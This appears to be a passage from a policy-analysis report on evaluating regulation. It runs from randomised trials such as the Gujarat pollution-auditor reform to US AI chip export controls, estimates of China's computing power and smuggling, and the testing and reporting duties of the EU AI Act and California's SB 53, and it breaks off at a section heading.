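The conclusion about savings also changed. The working paper reported that savings visits alone did not produce benefits similar to the full programme's. In the published version, Banerjee, Karlan and colleagues (2022) conclude that they did, but only for a short time. The full programme's effects may not last either. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that helped run the Ghana programme, reports that by the eighth year most differences between treated and untreated households there were too small to detect. Whether a component appears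 useful can therefore depend on when the evaluator measures its effects.

A newer trial in Ghana tests the programme without home visits. J-PAL's *Comparing Livelihood Approaches for the Ultra-Poor in Ghana* describes seven groups with 7,696 households in total, including the full programme, the programme minus coaching and a cash payment alone. Coaching accounts for about 30 percent of the cost, so a finance ministry would want to know how much it adds to the programme's effect. J-PAL lists the results as forthcoming.

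### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers can also randomise regulation. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They followed 473 factories for two years, of which 233 were under the new rules:

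- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lot.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 that factories in the other group reported paying on average.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80 percent, and pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The fall came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

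Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the four components, and say the sample was too small to randomise each one. The published figures support the point about sample size. If the components contributed equally and didn't interact, each would have reduced pollution by about 0.05, which is half the standard error of 0.10. Even a factorial trial, in which every factory contributes to every estimate, would have needed about 14 times as many factories to detect an effect that small. They also doubted that some components would work alone. For instance, paying auditors from a central fund achieves little if factories can still choose a lenient auditor.

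The later start of accuracy pay gives a hint about its effect. At the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations in the treated group relative to the other group, after adjusting for trends. However, the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of each year, and a new auditor with no ties to the factory might have reported higher readings even without accuracy pay. Randomising which auditors received accuracy pay would have separated its effect from that of reassignment.

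The same team ran a second experiment alongside this one, in which the government inspected some factories more often. They randomised the extra inspections separately within the treated and untreated groups, which made the two experiments a factorial trial of two packages. The pollution estimate of 0.21 uses only factories without the extra inspections, so it measures the effect of the audit reform when inspections were not increased.

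### What an AI regulator could vary

Nobody appears to have run a trial like Gujarat's on rules for AI companies. The closest current work randomly gives some people access to an AI system and not others, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets standards for such trials. These trials could help to justify an access rule by measuring what access enables people to do, but they don't measure whether the rule would keep determined users out.

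In *Avoiding Policy Malpractice in the Age of AI*, Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, suggests that legislatures write randomised trials into AI laws. Some laboratories might follow steps A, B and C when they test models or report on training, while others follow X, Y and Z, so the trial would not leave any laboratory unregulated. But this design compares two whole packages, so if the first group does better, nobody will know whether A, B or C was responsible. Mixing the steps, so that some laboratories follow A, Y and C, would turn the proposal into a factorial trial at little extra cost.

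Reporting formats are a good place to start, because the law can require the same information from every firm while varying how firms report it. A regulator could randomise whether firms report monthly or quarterly, and whether they fill in a fixed form or write a free description, then check which reports contain the fewest errors. This comparison would need firms to share data, and Brookings' *Experimenting with experimentation* offers model bills for technology policy trials in which companies must agree to do so.

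Random inspection would serve a second purpose as well, since it measures the outcome. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from a Washington think tank, proposed a register of exported AI chips and random checks that the chips were still with their owners. If S chips are abroad and smugglers have taken N of them, the number of checks needed to find at least one missing chip with probability p is

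ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S).

If 10,000 of 1 million chips have been smuggled, 229 random checks give about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of them missing. Each check has a 99 percent chance of picking a chip that is in place, so the chance that all 229 do is 0.99^229, or about 10 percent. Repeating the checks every six months would take about 460 checks a year.

Those checks would reveal large-scale smuggling but not whether inspections deter it. To find out, the regulator would have to randomly assign data centres to a high or a low inspection rate, tell them which applies, and later check a random sample of chips in both groups. If frequent inspection halved the share of missing chips from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the regulator would need about 4,700 checks in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the costs CNAS assumed, that would bring the programme's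 cost to nearly $13 million a year. In practice, the regulator would need more checks because smugglers probably take chips in batches, so the results of checks at the same site are not independent.

Current proposals mostly target inspections instead. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* described a draft American rule that would reserve possible on-site inspections for orders of 200,000 or more top-end chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests visits when remote checks find something odd. Targeting should catch more smugglers per visit, but the inspected sites will then differ from the others in ways that make a comparison misleading. A regulator could target most of its inspections and choose the rest at random.

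Phased start dates work when everyone will eventually face the same duty. BIS gave data centres that already served Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence under its November 2026 rule. It could have randomly given half of them 60 days and the other half 120, then compared the two groups between day 60 and day 120. Two months is long enough to observe whether data centres drop customers, but not whether Chinese developers train weaker models.

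Phasing that isn't random is less informative. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* recommends staged compliance for security features on chips, because some features are nearly ready and others need years of research. If each feature becomes compulsory for all chips on one date, an evaluator has only a before-and-after comparison. The EU has a different problem with its regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI products under a regulator's supervision. In May 2026, EU institutions provisionally agreed to move the deadline for national sandboxes to August 2027. Only one of the 27 member states had a sandbox running at the time, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Countries will now start at different times, but the early ones will probably be those with the most capable regulators.

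Expiry dates can also separate components at the end of a rule's life. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier recommends that AI laws lapse after a trial period unless legislators renew them against criteria set in advance. If the whole law lapses on one day, the evaluator can only compare having all the components with having none. Separate dates for single provisions would create periods with all components but one, which evaluators need to estimate what the missing component adds. These lapses would be planned versions of the sudden repeals that chip rules have already gone through. The safest provisions to let lapse are those that may duplicate others, such as a requirement for a second report on the same incident.

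Frazier also warns that legislators may offer an expiry clause to win over opponents and then renew the law without a serious review, and that vague renewal criteria leave firms guessing whether the duty will last. Both problems are easier to avoid if the law specifies from the start which outcome will be measured, when, and against what comparison.

### Objections and replies

The small number of firms is the most serious obstacle for rules on the largest models. If a rule covers six developers and the regulator picks three by lot, there are 20 possible draws, so even if all three chosen firms do better than the other three, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) notes a similar difficulty in trials of AI systems when the partner organisation consists of a single group.

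The usual solution is to randomise units smaller than a firm, such as shipments, data centres, models or reporting periods. For example, one developer could alternate between two report formats each quarter. This works only if treating one unit doesn't affect the others. In Gujarat, some auditors worked at both treated and untreated factories, and those who had recently had a reading checked at an untreated factory became more accurate at untreated factories. Similarly, a developer that improves its security for one model will probably improve it for all of them.

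Rare harms would take too long to measure in a trial. Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year and a rule halves it. By the same arithmetic as for the missing chips, a trial would need about 4,700 firm-years in each group, or more than nine centuries with ten developers. Regulators would have to measure behaviour instead, such as the accuracy of safety reports or the number of security holes that testers find. However, *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* cites the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who argues that the best indicators nearly always measure the problem itself. The Gujarat researchers could measure both reporting and pollution, and found that more honest reports led to lower pollution mainly where penalties were severe. Better reporting on AI safety may also change little without penalties.

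Firms may also behave differently because they know about the trial. Those with a late start date might comply early, which would make the measured effect too small, or do more of whatever the rule will forbid. Drawing lots for start dates would be a bad way to phase in a ban on buying chips, since the late group could stockpile them. It suits reporting and inspection duties better because there is nothing to stockpile. For inspections, Gujarat handled this by publishing the 20 percent chance of a repeat reading but not the dates. A short trial also gives firms little reason to invest in compliance, so it may understate what a permanent rule would achieve.

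Firms may object that a lottery burdens competitors unequally. Rotating the burden would partly address this objection, and so would paying for it, as the central fund in Gujarat did for audits. A phased start is easier to defend because the inequality is temporary. None of these measures justifies giving some firms a version of a rule that the regulator already believes is less safe.

A regulator should also be careful about applying the result after the other measures have changed. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about medical AI, where a successful trial supports only the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that it tested. Likewise, a trial of monthly reports in data centres that are also inspected would be a poor guide once inspections had stopped. In the invented example, reports reduce the number of missing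 chips by 14 per 1,000 with inspections and by only 2 per 1,000 without them.

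## Chip controls: following each measure to the quantity it is meant to change

Nobody randomised the American chip controls, so an evaluator has to rely on observational data. A ban on selling AI chips and a ban on selling chipmaking machines can both leave Chinese developers short of computing power. The chip ban cuts imports, while the machine ban cuts what Chinese factories can make. An evaluator who measures imports and factory output separately can learn something about each ban, even though both began on the same day.

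The method is to write out the causal chain and measure every link. A rule changes sales, and sales change the number of chips that Chinese companies hold. The chips determine how much computing power developers can use, which limits the models they can train and offer to customers. The middle of the chain is a sum:

usable computing power = u × (L + S + D + R),

where L stands for chips bought legally, S for smuggled chips, D for chips made in China and R for chips rented abroad, while u is the fraction of the chips' rated performance that developers get in practice. Researchers usually count in H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, this means dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022.

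A change in one term can cause a change in another. In the invented example, the country offset part of the chip rule's effect by renting 25 more units abroad, so an evaluator who measured only the chips the country owned would have overstated the effect by 25 units.

| Measure | Quantity it changes first | Trace that the other measures would not leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip sales | Legal imports (L) | Smuggling of the banned chips, and a higher price for them inside China |
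| Controls on chipmaking tools and memory | Chinese production (D) | Chinese chips with less densely packed transistors or slower memory |
| Entity List addition | One company's purchases | Shell companies that order on the listed company's behalf |
| Remote-access rule | Computing power rented abroad (R) | Empty space and lower rents in data centres that served Chinese customers |

A trace helps identify which measure had an effect, but its size is a poor guide to the total effect. Heavy smuggling, for example, may mean that a ban has sharply cut legal supply or that it is easy to evade.

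### How much computing power China has

Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The table uses Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) for legal and smuggled imports, its study of Huawei for domestic production, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) for China's share of the world total. Huawei, the telecommunications company, is also China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend.

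| Quantity | Best public figure |
|---|---|
| Legal imports of Nvidia's H20 chip, from 2024 to April 2025 | Almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Huawei's production in 2025 | 800,000 chips |
| Huawei's production in 2026, forecast | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents |
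| Computing power rented abroad | Unknown |
| Share of world AI computing power, end of 2025 | Just over 5%, without smuggled or rented chips |

Counting chips in H100-equivalents understates what China lost when the H20 became unavailable, because the unit leaves out memory speed. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory, which matters more when a model is writing answers for users. Chinese buyers evidently valued that memory, since they paid about $82,000 per H100-equivalent for H20s, when an H100 itself cost about $25,000 from the manufacturer.

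The smuggling estimate combines two approaches. The first uses indictments and press investigations to estimate how many chips went missing outside China, correcting for false allegations and undetected cases, and gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers inside China by the volume each one handles, and gives about 700,000. CNAS (2025) had tried a simpler version of the second approach, finding 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, with stock equal to perhaps 100,000 H100s.

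The two medians are close, but the evidence behind the first is thin. Two cases account for about 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. The other 50,000 or so may be in China or elsewhere. The estimate also depends on what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI considers rates of 10 percent and 80 percent both possible, and the lower rate implies eight times as much smuggling as the higher one.

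China's legal imports and domestic production came to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips therefore made up between a fifth and more than half of the computing power in China. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises China's share of the world total from 5 to about 8 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and production data, reports that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States.

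None of these shares include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud providers don't publish the amount and apparently don't report it to the US government either. BIS gave no figure when it announced the remote-access rule, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted. The rule, which is the newest measure, therefore acts on the quantity that outsiders know least about. Secrecy also affects the better-known quantities. According to Allen's 2025 *Written Testimony* to a US House committee, smugglers warned of an inspection have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines, so even a physical check can count chips that are no longer there.

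### Traces of the older measures

Large-scale smuggling seems to have started after BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023. Until then, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before the change, but industry sources told him that it was under way by early 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The timing suggests that the chip controls led to the smuggling, since controls on chipmaking machines don't directly create a new reason to smuggle Nvidia chips.

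The worldwide AI boom would have raised Chinese demand for chips even without the ban. Prices could help to separate the effects of the two, because a boom raises prices everywhere, while a ban raises them in China relative to other countries. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Scarce chips can sell at a premium anywhere, so a comparison with resale prices in a country such as Japan would be better evidence. The premium also means that the ban still has some effect when chips are smuggled, since a developer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same money.

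Trade records also show a discrepancy. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI regards the gap as consistent with smuggling, though two countries' customs figures often differ for more ordinary reasons.

Chipmaking machines are much harder to smuggle than chips because, as CSIS points out, manufacturers build them in small lots, and they are heavy and need skilled people to install and maintain them. Export controls should therefore limit sales of machines more reliably than sales of chips, at least for the machines that American allies also control. The effect is visible in the chips that China makes. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best mass-production process. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes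 Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million with the process for Nvidia's newest generation.

Huawei has also switched to smaller pieces of silicon. Its main chip of 2025 contained two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly from TSMC. The 2026 model, which depends much more on SMIC, uses two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is that larger pieces are more likely to contain defects, which are expensive on a less mature process. A ban on importing Nvidia's chips wouldn't cause this change. But nobody knows how good SMIC would have become with unrestricted machines, so any estimate of the effect's size depends on a scenario like the one from AI Frontiers.

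Memory currently limits Huawei more than processors do. The forecast for 2026 divides its production by the source of the memory.

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 |
| Old stocks from Samsung, and high-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips thus depend on foreign memory of a kind that BIS restricted in December 2024, but Huawei had stockpiled it beforehand. An evaluator who compared Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have concluded that the memory control did nothing, when its effect was still to come. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026 and estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

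A bottleneck determines which controls have an added effect. If every chip needs one processor and one set of memory, the scarcer component limits output. Suppose Huawei has processors for 140 chips and memory for 100. Ending the controls that limit processors would add no chips that year, while ending those that limit memory would add 40. Epoch AI expects the weakness of the processors to become a more important constraint by 2028, so the processor controls could come to have the larger added effect even if the rules stay the same. In practice, the two sets of controls overlap, because Chinese memory factories also need machines that the toolmaking controls cover.

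### Huawei and the Entity List

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and related rules on foreign-made goods later stopped TSMC from making its chips. Huawei reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to make 2 million pieces of silicon for its Ascend processors anyway, according to CSIS. A company hides its identity this way when a rule names it, so the shell companies are fairly specific evidence of the Entity List's effect. At two pieces per processor, 2 million are enough for a million processors, more than Huawei produced in all of 2025. TSMC stopped production when it discovered the fraud.

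The shell companies also show why it is hard to separate the effects of the list and the toolmaking controls. Without the toolmaking controls, SMIC might have made good chips for Huawei, and the ban on using TSMC would have set Huawei back much less. Without the ban on using TSMC, Huawei would hardly have needed SMIC. Each measure would have done little alone but has a large added effect when the other is in force.

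The chip controls also restrict what TSMC may make for other Chinese designers, so taking Huawei off the list today would probably achieve less than the two-measure account implies. The comparisons of listed and unlisted firms can't settle this, because they measured revenue and employment, not processors.

### Sixteen days of the remote-access rule

The remote-access rule should lower the price of renting chips, because data centres that lose Chinese customers have space to fill. Some in Asia have begun to approach American clients. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent within weeks, from $7.72 at the end of October 2026 to $7.19, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is consistent with the rule having an effect, but part of the fall may have come before BIS released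 the rule in mid-November, and the steady opening of new data centres could also lower prices. A larger fall in Malaysia than in, for example, Sweden would be stronger evidence that the rule contributed.

Licence applications from data centres that already serve Chinese companies should soon give BIS its first broad record of how much computing power those companies rent. The record will be incomplete because customers spread across unconnected sites could stay under the threshold. BIS adds together the computing power only of "linked" data centres, which share work over a network, as Morrison Foerster explains. Companies that leave before the February deadline will also be missing. To learn what the rule changed, BIS would need to ask applicants about the customers they had before 19 November.

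The most specific forecast of the rule's effect comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

We can calculate from the forecast how much Moonshot relies on overseas chips. Suppose a major model takes an amount of computing W, and Moonshot gets H per month from chips in China and O per month from chips abroad. The interval between models is W/(H + O) with overseas chips and W/H without them. If those intervals are 6 and 12 months, then O equals H, so Moonshot would be getting half its computing power for new models from abroad. If the interval without overseas chips is longer than 12 months, the share would be more than half.

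That can be treated as an upper estimate, because Moonshot could rent more chips in China or train a smaller model, and it has an interest in how officials on both sides see the rule. The company also planned to make K4 much larger than K3 and was already looking for more chips in July, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). If K4 needs twice as much computing as K3, the interval would double even without a new rule. The report compares K4 without overseas chips to the company's past schedule, but it should compare K4 with and without those chips.

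The rule and American companies' improved defenses against distillation are both slowing Chinese developers this autumn. Z.AI has missed its November target for its next flagship model partly because of those defenses. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the pressure on chips and on model outputs as arriving together. A count of late releases in 2027 would mix the effects of both.

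### What the reversals reveal

Repealing a rule reveals its added effect only if nothing else changes. The best-documented case, the H20 chip, did not meet this condition. BIS began requiring a licence for the chip in April 2025, and the United States relaxed the requirement in July. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20 and another Nvidia chip, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

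| | China allows purchases | China blocks purchases |
|---|---|---|
| United States allows sales | Large legal sales, until April 2025 | Few or none, later in 2025 |
| United States blocks sales | Few or none, April to July 2025 | Never observed, but necessarily few or none |

A legal sale needs both the American and Chinese governments to allow it. The American restriction ended a large trade in April, but lifting it in July did not bring the trade back. An evaluator who looked only at the repeal would conclude that the restriction had no effect. It had no added effect once Beijing had its own ban, but in the three months before that ban it stopped sales that Beijing still allowed.

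As with Chinese chip subsidies, an evaluator should count Beijing's ban as an effect of the American controls only if the controls prompted it.

The H20 rule also affected smuggling, but it is unclear by how much. Smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Slightly over half of those chips were probably B200s, a faster model that American companies had never been allowed to sell to China. Some of that trade would surely have happened without the H20 rule. Grey-market demand appeared to drop when the United States eased the rule, and Epoch AI can't tell whether it recovered after Beijing stepped in.

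The Trump administration's approval of the H200, announced on 8 December 2025, was a larger concession on paper. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues calculated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This figure measures the first link, what the rule permits. Estimating the effect on computing power requires knowing how many H200s reached Chinese customers, and in April 2026 Epoch AI still described the effect on legal shipments as uncertain.

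The AI Diffusion Rule is hardly a test. BIS gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of it, and stopped enforcing it that same month. Exporters had barely had to comply with the main duties, if at all, so dropping them could not release many sales that the rule had blocked. Companies may have postponed contracts or bought early while they expected the rule to apply, but that would be an effect of the announcement. The formal removal in November 2026 is even less informative, because BIS introduced the remote-access rule in the same document.

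### Slower progress or faster self-reliance

The best evidence for the view that the controls have slowed China comes from the middle of the chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Hudson Institute cites an IFP figure that puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2 percent of all American production. Huawei's Ascend data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

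This case also requires that the controls caused a good part of the deficit, which is plausible given what is known about machines and memory, and that computing power matters for the models. Huawei's rated performance probably overstates what developers can get out of each chip, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

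The opposing case rests on how Chinese companies and officials responded. CSIS points to Huawei, which recovered after 2019 by replacing American suppliers. *Escape Velocity*, by the American analyst firm Futurum, puts Huawei's revenue from AI chips at $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 and $4.73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. *Moore Threads forecasts sharp first-half revenue growth on AI demand* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Moore Threads, a smaller Chinese chip designer, expected its revenue for the first half of 2026 to have more than doubled. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power in the year to April 2026.

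These figures are weaker evidence of self-reliance than they look. Revenue from AI chips has also risen sharply outside China. Huawei could overtake Nvidia in China without making any more chips, simply because Nvidia's legal sales there had stopped. Huawei's revenue also includes sales of processors that contain Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory.

Part of the trend is also older than the chip controls. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents to earlier papers that used them. Papers from China accounted for 1 percent of the matches in 2000 and 26 percent in 2025, passing the American share in 2021. The October 2022 controls can't have caused that 2021 crossover, although the measures against Huawei could have contributed a little. Because the study tracked scientific phrases rather than chip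 production, its results are evidence more about the direction of Chinese research than about Huawei's output.

Both sides may be right about the link each describes. The controls could have cut imports and raised domestic production, and the net effect depends on which change was larger. Suppose, generously, that Huawei would have made no chips in 2026 without the controls. The controls would then have added 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. China would still have less computing power this year if free trade would have let it buy an extra 4 percent or so of Nvidia's output. Counting smuggled chips as a gain from the controls too, at the 2025 rate of 480,000 a year, raises the break-even point to about 6 percent.

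China has the world's second-largest AI industry, so it would very likely have bought more than that. Other Chinese chipmakers and rented chips would raise the break-even point, rented chips by an unknown amount, but they would have to raise it a lot to change this conclusion. On present evidence, the controls have reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers. The self-reliance argument works better as a forecast for the 2030s. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and nobody can yet measure what a Chinese industry built under controls will produce after that.

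### DeepSeek and the last link

Less computing power does not necessarily mean weaker models, and DeepSeek is the main example. Its R1 model, released in January 2025 after more than two years of controls, roughly matched the best American models of the time. Sceptics took this as proof that the controls had failed. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had trained V3, the model R1 was built on, on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the October 2023 revision. On that reading, R1's performance is mainly evidence of how the weak first version of the chip ban worked, not the stricter one that replaced it.

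The supporters' point about timing is sound, but it also means that the 2022 chip ban did not prevent what it was supposed to prevent. Later evidence about DeepSeek fits a shortage better. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its existing service on Western hardware. This is a sign of an effect on how much computing power the company can use from the chips it holds, which a count in H100-equivalents can't show.

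Efficiency gains do the most to weaken the link between chip supply and model performance. On 23 November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and which the company says matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. If developers can get the same performance from a fraction of the computing, an evaluator can no longer infer from a measured loss of chips how much worse the models are. As with DeepSeek's efficiency gains, scarcity may have prompted the improvement. An evaluator could check this by comparing how fast Chinese and American developers reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance after October 2023. This would not be easy, because the American companies with the most chips publish too little about their training.

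*Kimi K3 sparks new 'DeepSeek moment,' reshaping AI's winners and losers* (Yang, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, performed comparably with leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on several important tasks and cost much less. In late 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so the gap in models is far smaller than the gap in chips. The controls could still have had a large effect, since Chinese developers might have caught up or moved ahead without them. But the small gap in models is evidence against the claim that a shortage of chips leads directly to weak models.

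A shortage of computing power may be easier to see in how many people a company can serve than in how good its best model is. *Moonshot reportedly eyes IPO after Kimi K3 success* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions days after launching K3 because demand was too high. But a popular launch can also overwhelm a company with plenty of chips. Comparing how long such pauses last at Chinese and American companies after similar launches would give a better sign of whether Chinese developers are short of computing power.

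## Rules on models and on who may use them

Testing and security duties are meant to prevent accidents and misuse, and an evaluator can't count prevented incidents the way an evaluator of chip controls can count chips. The evaluator has to work from the evidence each duty produces, such as test results, incident reports, and delayed or cancelled releases.

Two laws contain most of these duties, and each introduced several at once. The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026.

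| Duty | EU AI Act | SB 53 | What an evaluator could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data | A public safety framework, and a report with each new model | Documents published, and errors in them |
| Testing | Test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks | Describe the tests in the framework, and follow it | Faults found and fixed, releases delayed |
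| Security | Protect the model and the hardware it runs on | Describe how the company protects model weights | Weaknesses that hired attackers find, and time taken to fix them |
| Incident reports | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reports filed, and the delay before each |
| Protection for staff who raise concerns | Not in this chapter | Bans retaliation | Concerns raised, and what the company did about them |

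The EU's testing, security and incident duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", and SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The largest developers therefore became subject to almost all the listed duties together. None of them has a testing duty without a reporting duty, so neither law provides the overlap needed to separate the effects of testing from those of reporting.

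Enforcement did start separately in the EU. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. In principle, comparing the months before and after that date would show what the threat of fines adds to the duties. But OpenAI paused some of its training that same month after a serious security incident, so a change in its behaviour could be due to either the threat of fines or the incident.

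SB 53 is also a way of gathering evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., Carnegie Endowment, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers public bodies to check their claims. A disclosure duty could therefore be worth keeping even if it prevents no accidents, because evaluators need its records to judge the other duties. Those records mostly begin when the duties take effect, so evaluators have little earlier data to compare them with.

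### One practice everywhere, and very few disasters

Comparing Europe with a place that has no such law doesn't reveal the effect of the EU rules when a company uses the same practice worldwide. If the EU law leads a developer to fix more faults before release, the model it sells in Canada improves by just as much, and difference-in-differences estimates the effect as zero.

OpenAI comes close to this situation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under both laws and uses "systemic risk" to mean the risks that either law defines. OpenAI already had a voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, whose April 2025 version barred the company from releasing models with dangerous capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. OpenAI calls that policy the foundation of its approach and says parts of it go beyond what the law requires. The company would probably have done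 much of its testing without either law.

Other developers had similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the features these policies share, including schedules for testing and conditions for halting development. The laws may have made these promises harder to abandon. To measure that effect, an evaluator would need to find a case where a company wanted to drop a promise but kept it because of the law.

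The same model can be released at different times in different places. Goswami and colleagues report that Apple and Meta restricted the launch of important AI features in the EU, citing regulatory uncertainty. Such a delay is easy to observe, but it may not be an effect of the AI Act, because EU privacy and competition law also apply to both companies. The delay is also a drawback of regulation, and doesn't show whether the features that did launch were safer.

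Companies also make different choices under the same laws. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An evaluator comparing a regulated company with an unregulated one would therefore have to allow for equally large differences in their managers' judgement.

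Counting disasters is no better, because seeing none in the first 16 months of a law is compatible with a true rate of two a year. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if one incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If such incidents occur independently at a rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in 16 months is exp(−1.33λ), which is 5 percent when λ is about 2.2.

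### What a rising number of reports means

Smaller faults are common enough to count, but the counts are easy to misread. The number of reports that a regulator receives is

reports = F × d × r,

where F is the number of faults, d is the share that the company detects and r is the share of detected faults that it reports. Better security or training should lower F. A testing duty should raise d, and a reporting duty should raise r.

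| | Faults | Share detected | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the package | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| After the package | 60 | 50% | 90% | 27 |

In this invented example, faults fall by 40 percent but reports nearly triple. A critic could cite the increase in reports as proof that the rules failed, and a company that stopped looking for faults would appear to have improved.

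To estimate d, the share of faults that the company's testers find, an evaluator can plant known faults in a test system and count how many the testers find. To estimate r, the share of found faults that the company reports, the evaluator can compare the company's internal fault log with the reports it filed. Dividing the number of reports by d × r then gives an estimate of F, the total number of faults. Planted faults must be about as hard to find as real ones, or the estimate of d will be wrong.

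### OpenAI's autumn of 2026

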